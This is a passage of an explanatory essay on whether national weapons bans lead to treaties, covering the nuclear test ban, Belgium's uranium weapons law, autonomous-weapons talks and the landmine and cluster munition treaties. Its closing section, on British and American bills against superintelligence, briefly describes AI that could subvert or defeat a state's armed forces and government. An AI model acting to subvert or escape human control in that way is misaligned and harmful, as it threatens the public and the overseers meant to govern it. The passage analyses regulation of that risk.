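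Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had avoided one veto, but the treaty itself created another. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s. This requirement was meant to bind every country that might be able to build a bomb, including India. But it also lets any of the 44 keep the treaty out of force indefinitely, and India has still not signed it.

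### The test ban in late 2026

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, although a spending bill that Congress passed in 1992 had helped to produce it. Party control had changed in between, and ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, whereas a spending bill needs only a simple majority in each house.

The Congressional Research Service lists nine of the 44 required ratifications as missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Even so, 188 states had signed by October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

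The pause in nuclear testing has held better than the treaty's legal status would suggest. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998, most recently in September 2017. Spaulding (2026) calculated in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* that on 14 January 2026 the current period without a nuclear explosion became the longest since the first test in 1945.

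In October 2025 President Donald Trump said that he had ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A defence bill then pending repeated an exception from a 1992 law, which lifts the ban on American tests if a foreign state tests. Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) shows how the exception moved from that law into the permanent code. After Trump's statement, the Washington Times (2025) reported that the exception in the bill would end the moratorium, although other countries had triggered it long before.

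The current dispute is over very small nuclear tests, which the United States accuses Russia and China of conducting. In February 2026, American officials alleged that China had carried out one in June 2020 and tried to hide it. China called the allegations "outright lies", according to Space War. The Arms Control Association considers the seismic data inconclusive. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and France interpret it as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association believes that Russia and China share this interpretation, but the Congressional Research Service cites a scientific study suggesting that they may allow themselves some tests just above that limit.

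Inspectors could examine a suspected test site if the treaty were in force. Until then, the monitoring network can record a tremor, but its data may not be enough to distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. The American nuclear weapons agency announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada in September 2026 to improve the detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026).

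Supporters of new American tests point to these alleged violations, as *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) does. If the allegations are true, the United States has been keeping a promise that its rivals have broken. In March, an official told the Senate that the government had not decided what kind of tests to conduct, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions (Republic World, 2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills to block or restrict such tests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States had not carried one out by October. President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia would respond in kind if other countries tested.

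### How a possessor's example differs from Belgium's

Belgium's landmine law could influence other governments only by persuading them. The United States, Russia and China had larger stocks of mines, and Belgium's decision to give up its own made none of them safer. A major possessor of a weapon can affect negotiations more directly. While the United States kept biological weapons for its own use, or planned more nuclear tests, its diplomats could not sign a treaty that banned them. Nixon removed that obstacle for biological weapons and Congress removed it for nuclear tests, which no small country could have done.

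A country that gives up a weapon can also reassure its rivals. Russia had less reason to test new warheads in 1993 if the United States was not testing any, and each year of restraint made the next easier to defend at home. This reassurance depends on what the rivals can verify. Nuclear tests shake the ground, so Russian scientists could check that the Americans had stopped testing. Soviet officials had no similar way to check that American laboratories had stopped developing biological weapons, and some did not believe they had.

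States that have a weapon may have their own reasons to give it up before others do, just as Belgium did after its mine producer had stopped production. The United States gave up biological weapons when it could rely on nuclear ones. It stopped nuclear testing after conducting more tests than all other countries combined, and Marsh concluded that it could keep its existing warheads reliable indefinitely without further tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued in 2025 that new tests would help Russia and China catch up, since the United States has more test data and better computers. A test ban therefore protects an American lead. Countries with less testing experience may see such a ban as a way to keep them behind, which helps explain why India resisted a treaty that required nothing comparable of the established nuclear powers.

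Even when a state that has a weapon holds back, a treaty may not follow. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration doubted that it could verify a ban, wanted to develop new warheads and went on testing. The Soviet Union extended its moratorium several times but resumed testing in February 1987, after about eighteen months.

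## National bans that no treaty has followed

On 22 March 2007 the Belgian House of Representatives voted to ban ammunition and armour containing depleted uranium. Governments have never started negotiating a treaty on depleted uranium. The ban was Belgium's third early ban in twelve years, and it came at a promising time, a month after the Oslo Process on cluster munitions began. One of the bill's main sponsors, Dirk Van der Maelen, had argued the year before that Belgium should ban cluster munitions first and then work for a treaty.

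Depleted uranium is the metal left over from enrichment, which makes uranium usable in most reactors and in bombs. It is about 1.7 times as dense as lead, so some armies make it into solid rods that pierce tank armour, and the United States also puts it in the armour of its tanks. When a rod hits a tank, part of it burns and leaves a fine dust that is toxic and slightly radioactive.

### What Belgium banned

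The Act of 11 May 2007 added "inert ammunition and armor" containing depleted uranium or any other industrially manufactured uranium to Belgium's list of prohibited weapons, in the English wording of the Moniteur Belge's *Belgian law against uranium weapons* (2007). The state could no longer deploy, store, sell, acquire or deliver these items, and it had three years to dismantle any it held. The Campaign Against Depleted Uranium's *Belgium Bans Uranium Weapons & Armour* reports that Belgium did not use depleted uranium, so the state probably had none to dismantle.

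At the last minute, members deleted the word "weapon" from the bill. The campaign explains that they wanted to keep the law from covering the American thermonuclear bombs at Kleine Brogel, a Belgian air base. Those bombs also contain uranium, so a general ban on uranium weapons might have made them illegal.

It is less clear whether American ammunition can still pass through Belgium. Shipments of depleted uranium regularly went through the port of Antwerp, and the campaign reported that the defence committee had agreed to prohibit transit. But American diplomats' contacts told them that the bill did not mention transit. Consistent with the contacts' account, the Act does not list transit among the activities it forbids the state. Belgian law separately forbids private individuals to transport weapons on the list, which may be what the campaign had in mind.

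Parliament also delayed the ban until June 2009, two years after the Act was published. According to the campaign, the government wanted time to promote the ban abroad and do more research, and the Dutch-speaking liberals wanted to know whether other countries would follow.

### Whether the ban was only a gesture

The bill's sponsors described it very differently to the American embassy. US Embassy Brussels' *Belgians set to pass bill barring use of depleted munitions* (2007), a confidential cable that WikiLeaks later published, reports that Van der Maelen and the chairman of the defence committee, Stef Goris, admitted the measure was "nothing more than a gesture". With elections due in June, the bill would please pacifists, an important group among the Flemish Socialists' voters, and help the Liberals look better to them. The two men also said they expected it to weaken a parallel push for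 stricter rules on cluster munitions, but in the same month Belgium banned investment in companies that make those weapons.

The diplomats believed they had protected American interests. According to the committee's report on the bill, Belgian troops could plan, assist and take part in operations in which allies fired depleted uranium. The embassy expected the law to pass and then "get placed on the shelf".

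What Van der Maelen told the embassy is poor evidence of his motives, because politicians have good reason to play down a law when a worried ally asks about it, and the campaigners, who had lobbied for the ban for more than three years, singled him out for praise. The embassy's judgement of the law's effects is more reliable, because Belgium gave up something it did not use and left its allies free to carry on. The Act is still slightly more than symbolic, since it prevents the Belgian army from buying uranium ammunition later and also covers armour, although the diplomats thought the bill applied only to munitions.

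### Waiting for a second country

Belgium's ban on uranium weapons took effect in June 2009, after a two-year delay. The International Coalition to Ban Uranium Weapons (ICBUW) had been convinced that other states would soon pass their own bans, which would give the campaign more influence internationally, but none had done so by then.

ICBUW's *Legal documents* lists three other attempts: an Irish draft law of 2009, a ban in Costa Rica and a bill that New Zealand rejected in 2012. It dates the Costa Rican ban to July 1995, twelve years before Belgium's, but ICBUW's *Legality of Depleted Uranium Weapons* (2025) gives 2011. Costa Rica probably passed its arms law in 1995 and later amended it to add the ban.

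Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so it could not show another defence ministry how to manage without the weapon. New Zealand would have been a more useful second country because it has armed forces and had belonged to the core group that steered the Oslo Process. In Granovetter's terms, Belgium acted first, but the next state would act only after more than one other state had.

ICBUW wrote a draft convention that would ban the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of uranium weapons and require their destruction, much as the Mine Ban Treaty does for mines. Since 2007, the UN General Assembly has passed a series of resolutions calling for transparency, assistance and a precautionary approach. None calls for a ban, yet the United States, Britain, France and Israel have repeatedly voted against them.

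### Why no treaty came

The harm from depleted uranium is harder to establish than the harm from landmines, because cancer has many causes and can take years to appear, and people who breathe in the dust have often breathed in other wartime pollutants too. ICBUW links exposure to cancer and birth defects. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded in 2001 and 2002 that for most soldiers any extra cancer risk would be too small to detect, but that the few with very heavy exposure, such as survivors inside a tank hit by a uranium rod, could suffer kidney damage and a higher risk of lung cancer. Some individuals have won in court, including a Gulf War soldier whose pension case is on ICBUW's list, but a tribunal can reasonably compensate one soldier on evidence that would not show a danger to a whole population.

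Campaigners therefore had nothing like the photographs of submunitions in Lebanese villages that CCW delegates saw in 2006. A picture of a patient with leukaemia does not show what caused the disease. But states have banned blinding lasers, which had hardly any victims, so weak evidence of harm cannot fully explain why no treaty followed.

The states that use depleted uranium also want to keep it. The United States and Britain fired it in the 1991 Gulf War, and both supplied it to Ukraine in 2023. Tungsten, which the German army uses, can do a similar job, but depleted uranium is a cheap by-product and performs very well against armour. American opposition did not stop the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, because dozens of other armies held those weapons and a treaty without the United States still required a good deal of disarmament. Far fewer countries have depleted uranium, so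 if the main users had stayed out, most members of a treaty would have had nothing to destroy.

In 2007, the campaign also warned that many governments would be busy with cluster munitions until the end of 2008. That may explain a slow start, but those governments have had plenty of time to act since then.

A second national ban might have mattered less than a government willing to organise negotiations. Neither Canada in 1996 nor Norway in 2006 had its own statutory ban when it invited other states to separate talks. No foreign ministry has made a similar offer on depleted uranium, probably because doing so would anger important allies, rely on disputed evidence and achieve little disarmament.

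Belgium's ban on uranium weapons counts against the idea that its earlier laws did much to bring about the treaties that followed them. The same parliament again acted first, with some of the same politicians and an organised campaign behind it, but no other country with an army followed. Defenders of early laws can reply that the uranium ban was a much weaker example. Belgium gave up large stocks of mines and artillery shells under its other two bans but apparently no uranium, so other defence ministries had nothing to learn from it.

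### What Belgium's 2018 resolution did

Belgium's parliament passed only a resolution on autonomous weapons, though the country often gets credit for a fourth ban. The Defense Post's *Belgium Calls for Ban on Use of Explosives in Cities* (2021) wrongly reported that in 2018 Belgium became the first country to "preemptively ban autonomous weapons".

Unlike the Acts of 1995, 2006 and 2007, the resolution did not amend the weapons law. It did not prohibit a Belgian company from developing an autonomous weapon or the defence ministry from buying one.

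The Defense Post's article was mainly about another Belgian resolution, on the use of explosive weapons in towns. Alma Taslidžan Al-osta, speaking for a network of organisations that campaign on the subject, welcomed that resolution and urged the authorities to make it "an official national position". She evidently did not regard a parliamentary resolution as government policy, let alone law.

No country appears to have passed a binding ban on autonomous weapons since. Some governments have policies that require human involvement, but these can be permissive. A 2012 Pentagon directive, for example, required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and allowed autonomous weapons that passed a special review.

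### The talks in Geneva

States began discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. In 2023 they asked the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair then produced a "rolling text", which delegations revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

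Most supporters of a treaty do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross sets out a two-tier approach, which it says the rolling text already follows. A treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict the others by limiting their targets and the area, duration and scale of their use. An air defence system that shoots down missiles could remain legal if it met those limits.

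On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted the report on its three years of work, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the pro-treaty group Lex International, considers the report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

The CCW's review conference in November was to make the next decision. Belgium, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They left the prohibitions for the negotiators to settle (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later 163 countries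 voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Belgium's part in the proposal was consistent with the 2018 resolution, which asked the government to seek an international prohibition. The resolution may have encouraged Belgian diplomats. But Austria has led on this issue for years, and hosted a large conference on it in 2024, without a national ban.

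Campaigners and journalists give different figures for the number of countries that want a treaty. Løvold puts it at 130. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 midway through the review conference, including states that were only open to negotiating. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, mentions around 100. Løvold's figure probably includes positions that governments took outside the conference, and some countries do not belong to the CCW.

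### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico and NPR). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. By contrast, Løvold reports that a dozen states wanted negotiators to finish within a year.

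The proposal to negotiate a protocol had majority support early in the week. According to Løvold, its wording changed as supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
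| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Delegates gossiped that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. According to Jurist, Russia said that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Belgium, Ireland, Brazil and Austria softened their demands in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they did so because they feared leaving with nothing.

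Under the final mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which required only a set of elements. The instrument's rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

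The change from elements to an instrument is formal progress, but it matters less than it seems because any one country can still veto the text, both in the expert group and afterwards. A Belgian statute would hardly have changed this outcome, since neither Russia nor the United States was waiting for a small country to go first.

### Blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a new weapon before armies used it widely. Its member states adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons by consensus in October 1995, at the same Vienna conference where they failed to agree on mines. The ICRC cites this protocol as proof that early action works.

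The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it does not forbid states to make or keep them. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they do not break the protocol if one of these lasers blinds someone by accident.

A national policy came first, but by only six weeks. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, while the United States had resisted one and its army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. On 1 September 1995 the American defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. Perry's decision resembled Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons more than a Belgian law, because it was an executive decision by a country that could have blocked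 the treaty. Other states had already been discussing draft wording for the protocol before Perry's announcement, which probably removed the most serious obstacle to finishing it.

The CCW also required consensus in 1995, so that rule alone cannot explain why the talks on autonomous weapons have gone so badly. The great powers could accept the laser protocol because it let them keep the lasers they valued most. The treaty the ICRC wants would restrict the ability that makes autonomous weapons attractive, which is to find and attack targets without waiting for a human operator. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.

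States may also have missed the chance to act before autonomous weapons were in use. Løvold mentions reports that such weapons have killed civilians in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had used drones capable of independent strikes in some instances but not widely, according to ABC News. A treaty adopted in 2028 might still limit the spread of these weapons, but armies will have had two more years to make plans that depend on them.

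### Whether the autonomous weapons talks have failed

When Canada and Norway announced their separate talks, each had about 30 governments that already supported a ban or a treaty. Even the lower count for autonomous weapons is about three times as high, although it includes governments that are merely willing to negotiate. Supporters also have a detailed draft, which their predecessors lacked.

However, several countries that now resist binding rules joined the earlier treaties. Britain and Japan belong to both, and Turkey joined the Mine Ban Treaty. If such countries stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would cover fewer of the armies likely to use them. Many of its members would be banning weapons they did not have, as would most potential members of a depleted uranium treaty. But members of an autonomous weapons treaty would also be promising not to acquire a technology that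 is still spreading.

Supporters of a treaty could bypass the CCW by holding a separate conference or by asking the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, to start negotiations. Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. Norway did so in November 2006, but no government seems to have done the same in November 2026. The new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.

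It is therefore too early to call the effort a failure. It is also a poor test of whether early bans lead to treaties, because no country appears to have passed such a ban. But around a hundred governments have come to support binding rules, or at least to consider them, before any parliament passed a ban, so an early ban is evidently not necessary to build that much support.

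## What the landmine and cluster munition treaties achieved without the major powers

A national law that helps bring about a treaty influences other countries only as much as the treaty does. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and most of the harm these weapons now cause occurs in countries outside the treaties.

The table shows where the two treaties stood in late 2026. The information on mine producers and users comes from Landmine Monitor (2025). The other landmine figures come from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), which both draw on the 2026 Landmine Monitor. The cluster munition figures come from Mines Action Canada (2026).

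| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions holding 179 million submunitions |
| States that make the weapon or reserve the right to | 12 (in 2025) | 18 |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants | 1,063 |
| Main recent state users | Myanmar and Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine |

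Members of the cluster munition convention have complied well with it. They have destroyed all the stocks they reported, according to Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), a paper for that year's review conference. There are no confirmed cases of a member using, making or transferring the weapon after joining, though researchers have not yet established who used it in Mali, a member state, in May 2026.

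Compliance with the landmine treaty has been less consistent. Ukraine, a member, appears to have fired anti-personnel mines around the city of Izium in 2022, and Thailand accuses Cambodia, another member, of laying new ones on their border in 2025, which Cambodia denies. But 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, and 32 members have cleared all their known minefields. Croatia finished clearing its own in March 2026, after almost thirty years.

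### What happened to casualties

The ICRC credits the Mine Ban Treaty with dramatically reducing casualties. This claim was easier to support in 2013, when researchers recorded fewer than 4,000 casualties, than it is now. The table gives the totals first published in the Monitor's annual reports.

| Year | Mines and explosive remnants | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 | 360 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 149 |
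| 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 219 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

These totals follow wars more closely than treaty membership. Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, accounted for half of the mine casualties in 2025. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, explains that both sides in Myanmar's civil war lay mines widely, while Syrians are mostly encountering old mines as they return home. Ukraine recorded at least 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties.

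The treaties may still have prevented many injuries. A mine destroyed in a depot cannot hurt anyone, and cleared land stays safe unless someone mines it again. Nobody knows how many of the 55 million destroyed mines would otherwise have been laid, so nobody can say how many people the landmine treaty has saved.

### How a ban can affect states that never joined

A treaty binds only its members, but it can also stigmatize a weapon among states that haven't joined. In 2025 Israel and Cambodia, both outside the cluster munition convention, protested that an enemy had used cluster munitions against them, which Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) takes as a sign of global stigma. The evidence is weak, because governments complain about most weapons used against them, and that September Israel took on a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

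The loss of markets is better evidence of the treaties' effect. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the Mine Ban Treaty with a fall in production and a "virtual end to transfers". When most countries have promised not to buy a weapon, few customers remain, and investors start to question the companies that make it. Singapore Technologies Engineering stopped making landmines and cluster munitions in 2015, although Singapore belongs to neither treaty. A year later the American company Textron stopped making its cluster bomb, saying that the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The Israeli contract shows that this effect can be reversed. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but production resumed once a large customer wanted the product.

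Alliances can also extend a treaty's rules to countries that have not joined. The United States moved its mines out of Norway, Italy and Spain after those countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Germany and Japan decided that they did not control the mines on American bases, so those stocks could stay. The drafters of the cluster munition convention expected such problems and included an article that lets members take part in operations with allies who have not joined. That made it easier for NATO countries to sign, but it also reduced the pressure on the United States.

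### American landmine policy, 1997 to 2026

The United States refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and has never joined, but it has changed its own mine policy several times. President Clinton said in 1998 that it would join by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives to mines. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004, but ordered U.S. forces to stop using mines without a self-destruct mechanism after 2010. In 2014 President Obama limited mine use to the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that drops it again.

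American conduct was much steadier than this suggests. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, the only known American use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States stopped making mines in 1997 and kept its 1992 moratorium on exporting them. It also became the largest donor to mine clearance, paying for much of what the treaty required without having joined it. This support was less secure than a legal obligation, and UN News (2025) reports that clearance programmes suffered when the United States froze the funding in 2025.

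Stigma probably explains part of that restraint. Clinton and Obama both treated the treaty as the standard American policy should approach, although it did not legally bind the United States. But the United States spent those years fighting insurgents and weak armies, usually with complete control of the air, and had little use for minefields. The export moratorium also began five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it.

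The moratorium ended in practice when the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin confirmed the decision on 20 November 2024. Ukraine needed the mines because Russia was now leading its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles. Landmine Monitor (2025) says the transfers broke a 32-year moratorium.

### Russia, China and India

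Russia's conduct gives little support to the idea that the norm restrains countries that haven't joined the treaties. Russia used mines in Chechnya after the landmine treaty opened for signature, and has used them in Ukraine since 2014, on a huge scale since 2022. It has also fired cluster munitions made in North Korea, which is evidence of a new trade in a weapon that most countries have stopped buying.

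China's record looks better. It restricted mine exports in 1996, has sent observers to the treaty's meetings and has helped other countries clear mines. However, it still produces the mines, and its restraint has not been seriously tested because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

India, which has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, laid around two million mines along its border with Pakistan after an attack on its parliament in December 2001 led it to expect war. The treaty had been in force for almost three years. Global Rift writes that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years, but that is true mainly of countries that were not expecting an invasion or a large land war.

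### The scholarly argument

Adam Bower, a scholar of international relations, makes the most developed case for treaties without the major powers in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which examines the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. He argues that a treaty supported by many smaller states can change what counts as acceptable conduct, and that powerful states then adjust what they do and how they justify it, even while refusing to join. On this view, repeated US promises to move closer to the Mine Ban Treaty are evidence that it worked.

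In 1996, before either weapons treaty existed, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance is often weak evidence of a treaty's power, because states tend to join agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. The armies that most valued mines stayed out of the landmine treaty, and several members left as soon as they began to value mines again. Bower's book came out before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when restraint was easier for the states that had not joined.

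Finland is a difficult case for the sceptics because joining the landmine treaty was a real sacrifice. It had relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia, but it joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Finland now plans to make a million new mines, starting in 2028. The treaty changed Finnish policy for about thirteen years, and undoing its effects will take several more.

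### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, arguing that the weapon would help against a massed attack, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, so at first the decision changed only what its army could buy.

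Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and on 1 April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five cited the worsening security situation and the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wanted to be able to mine the border within 48 hours of a threat, according to the Counter-IED Report.

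These governments intend to use their new freedom to acquire mines. Norwegian People's Aid says that Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million from Polish manufacturers. That number equals more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) also describes Polish and Finnish plans to make millions of mines.

The landmine treaty still constrains the countries that left it, because Germany, Britain and Canada, which lead the NATO forces in Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia, remain members. German, British and Canadian soldiers cannot lay mines or help their hosts lay them, which will complicate planning for a joint defence.

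Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the treaty, a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore declared that it was "suspending" the treaty for the duration of the war. It argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful under the treaty, and Canada and the UN also reject it. The drafters wrote the rule for this situation, since a ban that lapses in wartime would protect very few people. A country invaded by a state outside the treaty would understandably find the rule intolerable.

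The exits have not caused a general collapse. Membership fell only from 166 to 162. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026 while it was in an armed conflict. But the member count does not reflect military size. The new members have small armies or, in the case of the Marshall Islands, none, while Poland and Finland, which left, have two of the larger armies in Europe.

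### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. President Biden said Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells and needed a substitute until factories could make more. American law barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. The Pentagon put the rate for these shells at no more than 2.35 per cent, so Biden used a presidential waiver to send them. Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions* counts at least seven transfers up to October 2024. Some of the shells apparently passed through Germany, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

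Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reported in August that Turkey had asked the United States for permission to send Ukraine tens of thousands of old rockets, missiles and shells. The State Department notified Congress on 3 August, and the deal would be approved automatically unless Congress blocked it within 15 days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Госдеп США одобрил поставку Турцией Украине ракет ATACMS и кассетных боеприпасов* (2026). The German summary of that year's Monitor, published by Handicap International (2026), puts the planned delivery at nearly 50,000 munitions. Turkey had previously said it would not transfer cluster munitions, as bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026) notes.

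The United States abandoned its restraint on exports when a friendly army was short of ammunition, and Turkey's request went against its own earlier promise. Members of the convention have so far not done the same, although Lithuania withdrew before it faced such a choice. A legal commitment therefore seems to hold better under pressure than a policy adopted out of respect for a treaty the country hasn't joined.

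### Whether a national ban outlasts a treaty

Belgium has stayed in both treaties and has apparently left its own bans in place. If it withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, its national ban on landmines would continue, because leaving a treaty does not repeal a statute. That ban has had no time limit since 2000, so the cabinet could not let it lapse.

A domestic ban lasts only as long as parliament supports it. In 2025, all five countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty put the decision to their parliaments, which agreed within a few months. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18. These parliaments would have repealed a domestic ban as well. A statute adds more protection where the government can leave a treaty without asking parliament.

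In wartime, the mine ban treaty is legally stricter than a national law. Ukraine cannot lawfully leave the treaty until the war ends, whereas a parliament at war can repeal an ordinary law in a day.

### Proportional and all-or-nothing treaties

The landmine and cluster munition treaties can do good without the major powers because the harm from these weapons is local and adds up across states. Suppose ten states each cause 100 casualties a year with a weapon, and eight of them give it up. The total falls from 1,000 to 200, and the two holdouts can raise it again only by using the weapon more. The benefits of such a treaty are proportional to the share of the harm that its members used to cause.

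With some other dangers, a single actor could harm everyone. If each of the ten states could release a disease that would spread around the world, the eight that gave it up would still be exposed to the other two. Suppose each state outside the treaty has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing the disease per decade. With ten states outside, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With two outside, it falls to 19 per cent, which is a large improvement. But a release would be just as bad as before, and if one of the two is determined to go ahead, the restraint of the other nine would not prevent it.

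The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the same structure in 1983 using an imaginary round island where each landowner builds the sea wall in front of his own property. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is.

An all-or-nothing treaty works only if it includes every actor able to cause the harm. If only three states had that ability, an agreement among them could succeed, while an agreement among the other 190 would be worthless. The coalitions that banned landmines and cluster munitions also lacked the most powerful armies, but their treaties were not all-or-nothing, so they could claim a success for every weapons depot they emptied.

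## National bans on dangerous AI, proposed and in force

No country has made it illegal to build an AI system because of how capable it is. The two bills of September 2026 would make it illegal in Britain and the United States. The European Union already prohibits some uses of AI, but its law sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

These bills had to define superintelligence, which does not yet exist, without also banning today's ordinary AI systems. That is harder than defining a landmine, a weapon that soldiers already carry.

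### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel told MPs that such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The definition in the version he introduced differs from the draft's by only one plural, judging by the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes.

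This definition does not mention intelligence, computing power or test scores, so a company could not escape it by building the same system more cheaply. But it is very hard to apply in advance, because the only conclusive proof that a system can defeat the army and the police is that it has done so, and by then a court could do little about it. Some of the verbs are also much weaker than others. Many criminals "circumvent" the police, so the definition might cover a hacking program that helps them do serious damage.

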